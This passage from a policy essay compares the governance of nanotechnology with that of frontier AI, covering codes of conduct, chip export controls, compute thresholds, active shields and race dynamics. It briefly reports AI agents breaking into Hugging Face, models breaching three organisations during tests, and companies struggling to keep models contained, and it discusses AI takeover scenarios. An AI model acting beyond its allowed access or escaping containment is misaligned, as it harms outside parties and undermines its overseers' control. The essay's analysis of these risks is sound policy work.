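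Zyvex's support seems to have been sincere, but it required little of the company, which had no replicators to contain. Jacobstein acknowledged that explicit talk of long-term risks and possible regulation had made acceptance of the Guidelines difficult. He still believed that the Guidelines had met their longer-term goal of starting a useful discussion among researchers, policy makers and the public.

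Lewis, a friendly critic whose business maintained Foresight's website, thought the problem was timing. By 1975 biologists could already make recombinant DNA, and they needed rules before they could resume their experiments. Self-replicating molecular manufacturing was still decades away, and most scientists doubted that it would work. None of the research needed over the next decade depended on guidance about how to stop replicators escaping. He thought the nearest equivalent to recombinant DNA was nanomaterials, which were already on sale and had raised real health concerns. The European Commission chose that narrower subject for its own voluntary code. CORDIS's *commission adopts code of conduct for responsible nano research* reports that the Commission hoped universities, institutes and companies would sign it.

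Reynolds argued for writing rules early because Congress tends to learn about new technologies from alarming media coverage and then act quickly and badly. He thought well-considered guidelines already in circulation might restrain it. He also thought that a shared professional ethic would make every researcher a kind of inspector, able to notice misconduct that officials would miss. Both arguments are reasonable, but the second assumes an established profession, and an ethic agreed on by a few dozen enthusiasts may never reach the laboratory that eventually builds the technology.

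Lewis's objection applies most strongly to the detailed design rules. In 2000 the drafters specified audit trails and encryption for replicators, but four years later they awarded points on their own scorecards for not building replicators at all.

### Voluntary frameworks for AI

Unlike molecular nanotechnology, AI is already a working technology, and the leading companies have written rules for themselves. Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. It sets out safety levels modelled loosely on laboratory biosafety levels, with stricter protection for more capable models, much as the Asilomar scientists matched containment to risk. In the original version, the company pledged to pause development if it could not provide adequate safeguards.

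Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies more on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

The NIH had also loosened its rules, but it did so because evidence was growing that the experiments were safe, whereas Anthropic did so because of competition. Later events gave no sign that the danger had shrunk. Besides the Hugging Face break-in by OpenAI's agents, there was Anthropic's disclosure in July 2026 that its own models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

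OpenAI's equivalent is its Preparedness Framework, which defines "High" and "Critical" levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards that each requires. On 1 September 2026 the company announced that its GPT-6 Astra model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. Two days later OpenAI began releasing a restricted version to customers. The framework thus affected who could use the model and for what, but did not keep it off the market. The framework's 2025 edition also allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

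OpenAI and Anthropic have both paused some work voluntarily. OpenAI stopped part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in the summer of 2026, before the 11-day halt in September, and later shelved a planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. The companies lost time in a close race by pausing, which is better evidence of commitment than Zyvex's endorsement of the Guidelines. However, most of the pauses followed an incident, and in each case the company decided when to resume.

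On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. External auditors could do for AI what Foresight hoped random inspections would do for MNT, if the companies show them everything and a bad report has consequences. Rothblatt's objection to the scorecards also applies to the accord, because a company can fail an audit without legal penalty.

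### What made the NIH rules hold

Apart from the scientists' good intentions, the main reason the NIH rules worked as well as they did was that the agency paid for much of the research. A university that ignored the rules put its funding at risk. No public body has that power over the leading AI companies, which get their money from investors and customers.

Recombinant DNA research was also a small field in 1975, whose leading figures knew one another and could, in many cases, meet in one conference centre. Frontier AI is partly similar, since only a few companies can afford to train the strongest models, and the accord's six signatories include most of the American ones. But the accord has no Chinese signatories, although companies such as DeepSeek and Xiaomi publish capable open-weight models. A biologist who broke the rules in 1976 also risked the disapproval of the colleagues who reviewed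 his papers, whereas an AI company can more easily ignore the disapproval of a competitor.

The commercial stake in recombinant DNA was also smaller than that in AI. Genentech was founded in April 1976, three months before the NIH issued its guidelines, and its insulin project had $100,000 in venture capital that year. Even this modest commercial race led to a breach of the rules and a laboratory culture that made light of them. In 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of about $725 billion, much of it for AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*.

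The biologists also feared that others would regulate them if they did not regulate themselves. *Trust in Science* cites Berg's recollection that researchers expected a public debate to end in crippling restrictions on molecular biology. Asilomar then helped persuade Congress that it did not need to add restrictions of its own. AI companies currently have less reason to fear federal regulation. OpenAI asked for mandatory national rules on 9 September 2026, and within days Trump dismissed the idea of guardrails.

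Frontier AI therefore partly meets one of these conditions, a small number of developers, and largely lacks the others. A funder's pledge like the one Von Ehr proposed would require someone who could withhold something essential to AI developers. The closest equivalent to an NIH grant is probably the supply of advanced chips. Nvidia, the leading supplier, signed the accord, but a voluntary agreement does not oblige it to refuse customers who break the rules.

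## Control of materials, equipment and knowledge

Controlling materials and tools can stop a developer who ignores a code of conduct. Governments rely on such controls to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Natural uranium contains less than one per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the explosion, and enriching it to the roughly 90 per cent that weapon designers prefer takes a plant full of specialised centrifuges. The International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors account for civilian nuclear material, assumes that about 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form could be enough for one bomb. A scarce input that lets governments control a technology in this way is called a chokepoint.

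### Carbon in place of uranium

Mature MNT would not need a scarce raw material that governments could control. Jacobstein conceded this in the 2006 Foresight Guidelines, where he credited nuclear controls with partial success but pointed out that the raw materials for atomic weapons were not widely available, whereas mature MNT could run on carbon. The web page *Nanofactory* gives the main feedstock as natural gas, propane or acetylene, with small amounts of other elements such as oxygen, nitrogen and silicon. Phoenix (2002), in *Ethical Administration of Nanotechnology*, imagined a two-pound tabletop factory that ran on methanol and could copy itself from less than a dollar's worth. Some of these materials are also used as cooking fuel, so a government could not ration them without restricting that use too.

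In the *FAS Public Interest Report* (2003), a bulletin of the Federation of American Scientists, Phoenix gave another reason why nuclear technology is easier to control than molecular nanotechnology. Nuclear technology has only a few uses, such as bombs, power generation and cancer treatment, so a fairly small international effort has been able to monitor it. Nanofactories would make most kinds of manufactured goods, so inspectors would have far more owners to monitor, nearly all with a good reason for owning one.

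The biggest difference from nuclear controls is that a stolen nanofactory can make more nanofactories, while enough stolen enriched uranium for one bomb can make only one bomb. A factory that copied itself in a day could yield a billion factories in a month, according to GiveWell's *A conversation with Chris Phoenix on August 20, 2014* (2014). Jacobstein similarly argued that if a ban is 99.99 per cent effective, the 0.01 per cent who evade it may still develop and use the technology. Stopping most nanofactories may therefore achieve very little, even though stopping most nuclear material prevents most of the bombs.

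### The first tools and the knowledge to build them

A chokepoint might still exist before the technology matures, because the first assembler would need money, specialists and laboratory equipment. Phoenix guessed in 2003 that a successful programme might take several years and billions of dollars, but that a decade later it might cost only $100 million, which many companies and countries could afford. He also expected a working nanofactory to follow the first assembler in well under a year, because engineers could design it in advance. If he was right, controls on the early tools would have to begin early and would weaken every year.

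His timing was too optimistic. In 2003 he thought molecular manufacturing might arrive in as little as ten years, but in 2014 he estimated spending on it at only about $1 million a year, assuming no secret project existed. So nobody has tested his forecast of falling costs.

The early tools would also be hard to restrict without holding back much ordinary research. Phoenix named biotechnology, tiny electromechanical devices and scanning-probe microscopes, which can image and move individual atoms, as the technologies that were making the work easier, and all of them have other uses. Watching scientists might not reveal a secret project either. Phoenix told GiveWell that such a project would need physicists and chemists, but not necessarily leading ones, so outsiders might never notice that anyone had stopped publishing.

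One tactic Drexler considered in *Engines of Creation* was keeping the workings of assemblers secret even while other people used their products. A self-destructing shell like the one around his proposed sealed laboratory could stop a buyer from opening a machine to see how it worked. But Drexler thought secrecy could only delay the spread of the technology. Other researchers can study the same chemistry, and just knowing that somebody has succeeded helps them.

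A delay might still be worthwhile if people used it to prepare. In 2003 the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology estimated that creating an international body to oversee MNT might take twenty years.

### How a restricted nanofactory would work

The Center wanted to give almost everyone a nanofactory and control what the machines could make. In *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology* (2003), Phoenix and Mike Treder, the Center's executive director, described a personal nanofactory about the size of a microwave oven. Every instruction to the molecular tools inside it would have to pass through a single interface.

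Phoenix and Treder considered a factory with a fixed set of safe designs, much like Drexler's limited assembler, and thought it fairly reliable but not very useful. They preferred a factory connected to a central library of designs, to which an authority could add later. A request to make something would go through these steps:

1. The user picks a design from the library.
2. The factory contacts the central controller over an encrypted link, checks that it is talking to the real one, and asks for permission.
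3. The factory checks the design's cryptographic signature, a code that only the library can produce.
4. The system checks any conditions attached to the design. Some medical tools might need a doctor's request, a commercial product might need a payment, and some countries might not allow the item at all.
5. If everything is in order, the factory builds the item. Otherwise it refuses.

The connection could be permanent, and a factory cut off from the network would disable itself for good. The authority would know where each factory was, could shut down a model found to have a flaw, and would be alerted immediately if somebody tried to take a factory apart. Phoenix and Treder expected a failed attempt to lead to the owner's immediate arrest.

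They also wanted people to be able to invent things, so they proposed giving designers ready-made blocks about a thousand atoms on a side, several times smaller than a bacterium. A block could hold a motor or a computer, but none would contain the machinery for building with molecules. Designers could therefore make almost anything except a new kind of nanofactory. Software would assess most designs based on their stored energy, mechanical strength and computing power, and people would review the riskier ones.

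The factory could copy itself freely, because the copy would have the same restrictions. Phoenix and Treder thought this removed the usual choice between banning the technology and leaving it unrestricted. The authority could allow unlimited numbers of factories and restrict only what they could make.

This scheme depends on nobody ever breaking the nanofactory's restrictions. Phoenix and Treder admitted that anyone who found a way to build unapproved products could make an unrestricted factory and distribute copies of it, but they judged that the control structure could be made "virtually unbreakable". The cryptography they relied on was already used in smart cards and digital phones, and it is mathematically sound, but attackers usually target the device or the people who hold the keys. The film industry's encryption for DVDs failed in 1999, when programmers published software that removed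 it. The studios could tolerate some piracy, but a single nanofactory with its restrictions removed might be enough to defeat the whole scheme.

The shutdown rule would also interfere with disaster relief. Phoenix and Treder hoped that nanofactories would supply cheap emergency aid, but a disaster that brought down the network would permanently disable the factories in the area.

### Who would run the system

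Whoever keeps the library decides what everyone else may make. In October 2003, the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's *CRN Issues Call for Global Administration of Molecular Nanotechnology* argued that no existing body could manage the job and called for a new international one. The Center also wanted a single international programme to develop the technology. The Kurzweil Library's *Dealing with future nanotech dangers* quotes the Center's conclusion that an early and closely guarded programme would probably keep the most control in the long run.

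The reason for having only one programme is that once people knew a nanofactory worked, an independent project could build one more easily and at less cost, and leave out the restrictions. Phoenix and Treder therefore wanted the authority to distribute restricted factories widely and soon, so that few people would have a motive to develop their own. People who could not afford a machine that could make water filters and mosquito nets would have a strong motive to steal or crack it, so too much restriction would create the black market it was meant to prevent.

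Phoenix doubted that one kind of organisation could run such a system. His 2002 paper compared the working ethics of three groups: guardians (such as police and armies), traders, and people who share information freely (such as open-source programmers). Guardians would want to control every factory completely, which would block most of the humanitarian benefit. Traders would want to suppress free designs, and open-source designers would resist both. He proposed separate organisations with clear lines of responsibility between them. Even so, he thought that a nanotechnology police force would need broad powers to use force on "random people or property" and would have to be incorruptible.

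Treder described the difficulty of enforcement more plainly in a 2006 article in *The Journal of Geoethical Nanotechnology*. A small nanofactory could make a larger one, so a traveller could carry one the size of a penny into a country that prohibited them. Treder accepted that it might be impossible to control where nanofactories exist, but he still favoured a single international programme "in an ideal world", with the agreements in place before the technology arrived.

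By 2014 Phoenix had reversed part of this position. He told GiveWell that development by a public community of hobbyists and academics would be safer than a secret government project, because it would be more gradual, would lack the military component, and would be less likely to give one country a decisive lead. He suggested that a philanthropist could pay scientists to design cheap tool kits for hobby groups. This plan gives up the chance to restrict access to the first tools in exchange for more warning and a smaller chance of war. Which approach is safer depends on whether states or small groups are the greater danger, and Phoenix was unsure enough of his analysis to want a panel of experts to check it first.

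### Chips as a chokepoint for AI

The supply of specialised chips is a chokepoint for AI that mature MNT would lack. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of these chips running for months. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print their finest features. Sastry, Heim and colleagues argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that computing power is a good target for regulation because outsiders can detect it, suppliers can withhold it, officials can count it, and few firms produce it. Enriched uranium has similar properties, but data and algorithms, the other main ingredients of AI, have almost none of them.

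The United States began to use this chokepoint against China in October 2022, when it restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips and of the equipment for making them. It tightened the rules a year later. The second Trump administration later relaxed some of them. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to review licence applications for chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. One condition limited how many chips a company could ship to China relative to its American sales.

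Few chips seem to have gone to China under the new policy. Nvidia assumed no data-centre revenue from China in its August 2026 sales forecast, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA's AI Empire Crushes Q2 Estimates As Data Center Demand Soars* (2026). The Chinese government has also discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's chips, so American licensing may not be the only cause.

Smugglers partly evade the controls on AI chips. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips reached China illegally in 2024, with 140,000 as their middle estimate. That is enough to train a frontier model. But smuggled chips cannot make more chips, so smugglers must keep obtaining new ones, and controls that they partly evade still raise their costs and limit the number of chips they can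 get.

Lawmakers also use computing power to decide which models to regulate. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's frontier AI law, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and New York's RAISE Act will use the same figure from January 2027. These laws require developers to take steps such as publishing safety plans and reporting serious incidents, but they do not ration chips or require permission to train.

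The United States has also tried once to control trained models. A rule issued in January 2025 would have required export licences for the parameters of the most capable closed models. It exempted open-weight models, whose parameters are already public. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule before it took effect. Like Drexler's hidden designs, a model's parameters are information, so a thief who copies them once can keep them permanently.

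### How long the chokepoint lasts

Phoenix warned in 2002 that the supercomputers covered by export controls would soon be desktop computers. This had already happened by 1999, when Apple advertised its Power Mac G4 as a personal computer so fast that American export rules treated it as a supercomputer.

Better algorithms, as well as better chips, erode the threshold for AI, because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computation. Suppose a capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today. An Nvidia H100, a chip released in 2022, can do about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so the run would occupy about 29,000 of them for 100 days. The table gives the requirement in later years if the computation needed falls by a factor of three or six each year.

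| Years from now | FLOP at 3× a year | H100s for 100 days | FLOP at 6× a year | H100s for 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 10²⁶ | 29,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 9,600 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 4,800 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 800 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,070 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 130 |

Regulators would find it hard to spot 130 chips, which fit into 17 ordinary servers. The compute needed for the capability would also fall below the European threshold after about two years at the slower rate and about 15 months at the faster one.

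Estimates of the real rate vary widely. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found that the computation needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. Over three years, this is a fall by a factor of about 23, with a range of 6 to nearly 150. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, December 2025), which combines many tests into one scale of capability, gave higher estimates that were broadly consistent with the earlier work.

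One comparison gives a rough estimate of how quickly the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. DeepSeek's reported figures for its V3 model, released 21 months later in December 2024, imply about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. V3 was clearly better and used about a sixth of the computation, so the amount needed fell by a factor of at least about three a year. DeepSeek also published the model's parameters, so others could use it without repeating the training.

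In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) argued that much of the measured algorithmic progress came from a few changes whose benefit grows with the size of the training run. If so, a small developer with a few hundred chips gains much less from new algorithms than the average rate suggests, and the dates in the last rows of the table are too early.

Open-weight models shorten the time before a new AI capability is available to everyone. Cottier, You and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Behind Are Open Models?*, found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by five to 22 months, depending on the test. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated an average lag of about three months on its own capability index. The two estimates used different methods, so the lag may not have shrunk as much as they suggest. The true lag may also be longer than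 measured, because developers may tune open models to do well on public tests and companies sometimes keep their strongest models private for months. But even a lag of a year or two is short for a government that hopes to keep a dangerous capability out of general use.

The main counterargument is that the leading developers also keep using more computing power. If training runs kept growing at the rate reported in *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models Grows by 4-5x per Year* (Sevilla and Roldán, 2024), a developer who matched the leaders at 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 10²⁸ three years later to keep up. Better algorithms would not close the gap, because the leaders use them as well. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) concluded that the developers with the most computing power will probably discover dangerous capabilities first,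 and that others will reach them later. Control of chips could therefore determine who discovers these capabilities first and how much time everyone else has to prepare.

Whether that is enough depends on the danger. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon can still do so when much stronger models exist, so controlling chips only postpones the problem. If the danger is that one side's AI will outmatch the other's, for example in attacking and defending computer networks, then relative strength matters, and controlling chips remains useful as long as scale gives an advantage.

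Computing power also limits what people can do with a finished model. Anyone can copy an open-weight model in minutes, but each running copy needs hardware, so running a million copies takes a great deal of it. A nanofactory would have no such limit, because it would make its own hardware. It could also make hardware for AI, so the owner of an unrestricted nanofactory would not need to buy chips. Phoenix and Treder expected molecular manufacturing to fit a trillion computers into a cubic centimetre.

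## Keeping a lead and building defences

Controls on tools and materials can at best delay a dangerous technology, and Drexler's main strategy in *Engines of Creation* was to make use of that delay. He expected attempts to stop the research everywhere to fail. He therefore wanted responsible developers to be the "leading force", his term for whoever builds assemblers first, and to have defences ready before anyone else could make dangerous replicators.

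### The plan step by step

Drexler hoped that the leading force would be a group of cooperating democracies. His plan runs roughly as follows:

1. The democracies stay ahead in the research that leads to assemblers.
2. They use their lead to be cautious, working in sealed laboratories and giving the public only limited assemblers.
3. They gain time, because nobody else yet has an unlimited assembler.
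4. They spend this time designing and testing active shields, which are automated defences that destroy dangerous replicators but are useless for attack.
5. They put the shields in place before anyone else can make such replicators.

The plan fails if the lead is shorter than the time it takes to build a shield. Drexler admitted that a dangerous replicator would be much simpler to design than a system able to stop all such replicators, just as a bacterium is much simpler than an immune system. If equally skilled attackers and defenders started together, the attackers would finish first, so the defenders need a head start.

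Drexler used an example from the space weapons of the 1980s to explain how a defence could be useless for attack. The novelist John Robert Marlow reprints the passage in *The Superswarm Option* (2004). An automated system in orbit would watch for a mass launch of missiles, judge whether it was a first strike, and shoot the missiles down. It would ignore anything smaller, so its builders could not use it to blockade space. It could not tell one side's missiles from the other's, and no general would command it from day to day. Drexler thought the democracies could build such a system on their own if they let other countries verify what it would and would not do.

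The builders would still know things their rivals did not, such as how many missiles the system would let through. Inspectors would also have to look for a hidden override, and failing to find one would not prove that none existed.

### Why Drexler thought defenders could win

Drexler cited the immune system as evidence that molecular defences can work. White blood cells recognise and destroy invaders, including some that are new to the body, and he imagined nanomachines that would do the same to replicators. The immune system shows that such a defence is possible, but it also fails to stop some infections and sometimes attacks the body it protects. A species can survive the deaths of many of its members, but one complete failure of a shield around the only inhabited planet might leave no survivors.

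Drexler also expected defenders to have the advantage of home ground. They could spread their machines widely before any attack, while an attacker would have to start small and multiply. A head start would also let engineers run both sides of the arms race in the laboratory, building replicators and shields until they found a defence that reliably won. These tests would cover only the attacks the engineers thought of. Drexler accepted that a shield must cope with every threat that intelligent opponents could design, a much harder standard than coping with nature or clumsy users.

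### Heat as a limit and a warning

Drexler gave no figures for how much warning a shield would have. Freitas (2000) tried to supply them in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*. He asked how quickly replicators could consume the biosphere by eating living things, which provide both carbon and energy.

He estimated that the smallest workable replicator would have about 70 million atoms and could copy itself in about 100 seconds, ten times faster than Drexler's example. If nothing else slowed it down, its descendants could convert all life on Earth in a little over two hours. But replicators released in one place and carried by the wind at ten metres a second would take about a month to spread around the world. An attacker who released them at 10,000 evenly spaced sites could cut this to six hours. A shortage of sulphur, which the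 existing designs use, might make copying up to 41 times slower.

Waste heat is a tighter limit. Freitas assumed that building a kilogram of replicators would release about 100 million joules. He put the mass of all living things at about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, so converting it would release around

5 × 10¹⁵ kg × 10⁸ J/kg = 5 × 10²³ J.

The Earth gets rid of heat by radiating it into space, and a warmer surface radiates more. The power radiated is

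*P* = 4π*R*²*εσT*⁴,

where *R* is the Earth's radius, *T* is its surface temperature above absolute zero, *σ* is a physical constant and *ε* measures how well the surface radiates. Under this formula, a surface 4°C warmer sheds about 10¹⁶ watts more than before, which is several hundred times the power that people use. Dividing the energy by this power gives about 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or 20 months. Replicators that worked faster would heat the planet more. Even if they brought the whole surface to the boiling point of water, the same sum gives about two weeks, and by then they would be cooking their own food.

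The warming could come much sooner than the 20 months in this calculation. By the same figures, replicators that were already spread around the world and doubled at full speed would reach the 4°C limit in under two hours. They would then have consumed only about two millionths of the biosphere, and would have to slow down a great deal or keep raising the temperature. Freitas argued that the heat would reveal them while nearly everything was still alive. Replicators could avoid this by growing slowly, but he calculated that they would then need many years. He also calculated that plants might regrow as fast as the replicators ate them unless the loss exceeded somewhere between 0.4 and 10 per cent of all biomass a year.

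His result depends heavily on the figure of 100 million joules. Drexler had suggested that nearly reversible chemistry might in theory need only a thousandth as much, which would shorten the 20 months to about 14 hours. Freitas replied that no known design could do this, and that a machine able to digest every kind of living matter would probably be wasteful. His reply seems a reasonable guess about the engineering of early machines, but it doesn't rest on a law of physics.

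Freitas also examined replicators that would first multiply on something other than living things:

- "Gray plankton" would grow on the sea floor using methane. Existing instruments could detect their heat once they weighed about 20,000 tonnes, when they would have used less than a billionth of the carbon there.
- "Gray lichens" would build themselves from rock and run on sunlight. They would need at least 2.6 years to match the mass of all living things.
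- "Gray dust" would float in the air, taking carbon from carbon dioxide and energy from the sun, until it blocked the sunlight.

Gray dust leaves the least time to respond. Starting from one machine, and ignoring the time needed to spread, it could dim sunlight by one per cent in 1.85 days and block it completely about three and a half hours later, at two days. Freitas proposed catching the dust with a net of extremely fine fibres, carried by defensive machines that could not copy themselves. An 88-kilogram package launched from each of a million sites would cover the Earth, and the net would sweep the atmosphere once in about 24 hours. This is too slow to prevent darkness if the alarm comes only when sunlight has dimmed by one per cent, so the plan needs better dust monitors to give earlier warning. He added that the dust would stop growing exponentially once its particles shaded each other,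 which would let the defenders catch up.

An attacker who wanted to kill, and did not care about making more replicators, would be harder to stop. Freitas expected such an attacker to build up numbers secretly and then switch every machine to destruction at once. During the build-up, defenders would have three advantages: they could have a larger force ready, they would not need to spend effort on copying, and breaking a machine is easier than making one. Once the destruction began, only the first would still be a full advantage. To find the attacking machines earlier, defenders could use tiny monitors. Freitas calculated that 10²¹ of them could inspect every plant, animal and fungal cell on Earth about once a year. They would fill only about 1,000 cubic metres and use ten gigawatts, but they would have to enter the cells of every person alive.

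His recommendations follow from these figures. He wanted an immediate international moratorium on experiments with autonomous foraging replicators, though not on software simulations or on safer designs such as broadcast architecture. He also wanted satellites to monitor the Earth's surface continuously in infrared for unexplained hot spots. Finally, he called for a long research programme on countermeasures, including ways for defensive machines to tell friends from enemies, followed by sampling of land, sea and air as the technology developed.

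In *Freitas on Gray Goo*, the computer scientist Hal Finney (2000) thanked Freitas for providing hard numbers but had several concerns about the paper. A reply, *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, made the broader criticism that the first military uses of nanotechnology would be diamond-hulled fighter jets and mass-produced nuclear weapons, which people would have to survive before anybody could release dust. Freitas could therefore be right in every detail without having shown a safe path to the technology. Heat sensors would be little use against a country openly building ordinary weapons at enormous speed.

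### Shields as a danger in themselves

A global defence against replicators would itself consist of powerful machines present everywhere. Freitas and Merkle quoted Bill Joy, who called Freitas's idea "so outlandishly dangerous that I can't imagine we would attempt to deploy it". They replied that a ban would mainly hold back responsible groups and leave them undefended when somebody else built the weapons. They also quoted Joy's 2003 comment that people should "give the good guys a head start", which they took as an admission. But someone can want responsible developers to lead and still oppose filling the world with defensive machines.

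Marlow called active shields "seemingly suicidal", partly because he thought they would need an infallible artificial intelligence. He suggested a swarm of simpler machines spread through the air, the oceans and the ground. Each would constantly send its neighbours a signal that all was well, and if the signals in an area weakened, the machines around it would attack. The swarm would have no central command that an enemy could capture. Marlow conceded that his plan was "clearly insane" and that nobody could stop the swarm if it went wrong on a large scale.

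He also saw that a molecular shield cannot exist before molecular machines do, so the danger would be greatest at the start. For that period he proposed putting the first laboratories in remote places, each with a fusion bomb set to explode if anything escaped.

Even a shield that worked perfectly would give its owner great power. Its machines would have to identify dangerous replicators, and whoever defined "dangerous" could include a rival's factories. A rival that saw the shield nearing completion might therefore attack before it was ready. Gubrud warned in a 1997 paper that failing to consider alternatives to unilateral "peace through strength" put the world on course for another world war. Drexler wanted the democracies to use their strength to gain time for a defence that threatened nobody. But other governments would at first see only the strength, and would have to trust that the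 defence would not threaten them.

### Watchers that watch each other

Christine Peterson, who co-founded the Foresight Institute with Drexler, later tried to keep the shield without giving anyone control of it. *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, which she wrote with Miller and Duettmann, proposed a network of defensive systems belonging to different parties. Each system would watch for dangerous activity and also watch the others, and if one misbehaved, the rest would together be strong enough to stop it. The designs would be public, and all parties would switch on their systems at the same time.

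The network would need to monitor very small laboratories, which could mean surveillance of everyone. Peterson and colleagues wanted automated monitors that reveal nothing to any human unless they detect an activity that everyone has agreed in advance to treat as dangerous. Foresight Institute's later chapter *Defend Against Physical Threats* compares this to a bomb-sniffing dog, which gives its handler no information about anything else in a bag. Modern cryptography makes partial versions possible, such as a system that can check an encrypted photograph for one suspect's face. It is much harder to prove that a monitor is not secretly leaking other information, because a leak leaves no trace that the other watchers can see.

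A state that can build a shield with limits on its own power can also choose to build one without them, and one precedent is discouraging. William Binney, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, started a surveillance system called ThinThread that kept data about individuals encrypted unless a judge found probable cause to suspect a serious crime. The agency cancelled it shortly before the attacks of September 2001 and eventually replaced it with a similar system that lacked those protections.

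Deploying the shield remains an unsolved problem. Engineers could simulate a complete shield years before anyone could build it, giving all parties time to agree on the design. But each party would also know that the first to build it might be able to disarm the others, and fear of this could lead even peaceful governments to strike first. Peterson and colleagues wrote that they saw "no simple answer". The Foresight Institute chapter concedes the same and describes a "great fear that an active shield is itself a permanent military takeover", but argues that people should still try, because otherwise they will get automated surveillance with no internal controls.

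### Which technology should come first

Drexler's shields relied on AI. He expected defenders to have designs equal to "a million-year lead in technology", which human engineers could not produce in the time any realistic lead would give them. He based the figure on his estimate that computers built by assemblers could think about a million times as fast as a brain, so one year of automated engineering would equal a million years of human work. The leading force would therefore need AI capable of this engineering and reliable enough for people to trust the result.

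In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom similarly argued for differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. He therefore preferred superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every field, to come before MNT. He reasoned that a superintelligence that did what people wanted could manage the dangers of MNT, for example by designing the shields. MNT could not manage the dangers of superintelligence, and the much faster computers it supplied might help somebody build one without understanding it.

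Suppose, for illustration, that MNT carries a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe and superintelligence 20 per cent. If superintelligence comes first and then removes the danger from MNT, the chance of survival is 80 per cent. If MNT comes first, people have to survive both, and the chance is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 per cent.

Bostrom recognised that a delay could reverse the result if people used it to learn how to make superintelligence safer. In this example, the extra years would have to cut the risk from superintelligence from 20 per cent to below about 11 per cent. Nobody knows whether they would, which depends mostly on whether safety research advances faster than the machines improve.

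Another assumption in the argument is that each technology arrives all at once. AI that falls well short of superintelligence could speed up the design of molecular machines, including weapons, before any AI could design a reliable shield. Since replicators are easier to design than shields, such AI might help attackers first. Drexler later suggested using AI systems that each handle a limited kind of problem. These might supply the engineering without a single agent that could act on its own, but an attacker could use them too.

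Peterson and colleagues rejected the assumption that one superintelligence would or should end up in charge. They argued that designers who could control a superintelligence could also prevent it from taking over and spread the technology among many owners, whose AI systems would check each other. No one would then have to choose one set of goals for the whole world. But the first developer would have to give up its lead voluntarily, which is the same difficulty they had found with shields.

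AI has developed far ahead of MNT, mainly because it attracted money and MNT did not. Nobody chose this order for safety reasons. Bostrom's preference for this order has been only partly met, because his argument depends on an AI that people can trust to defend the planet. Companies in 2026 are still struggling to keep their own models inside test environments.

### A safety-minded leader in AI

Some AI developers have made an argument very like Drexler's about themselves. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic reasoned that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better for developers who care about safety to be at the frontier, where they can study the strongest models and influence the standards that others follow.

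Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, extended the argument to countries in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), nine years after he took part in the interview with Drexler. He proposed that a coalition of democracies should secure its supply of chips, develop AI quickly and slow its adversaries' access. The coalition would then have military superiority and could offer a share of the benefits to countries that joined it. The proposal closely resembles Drexler's first three steps but has no exact counterpart to the active shield, so it is less clear when the coalition could safely stop trying to stay ahead.

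Critics object that trying to lead makes everyone else hurry. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team can gain speed by taking less care, and the winner's level of care determines the chance of disaster. A team that knows it is far ahead can take more care, but teams that know they are close together take less, so learning about each other's progress can make the race more dangerous. The risk also tends to rise with the number of teams and with how much each would hate to see another win.

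The history of the leading AI companies closely fits this model. OpenAI's founders started it in 2015 partly because they worried about Google's dominance of the field, and a group that left OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021, partly because of concerns about safety. Both groups had serious reasons for starting a new company, but they also added strong competitors.

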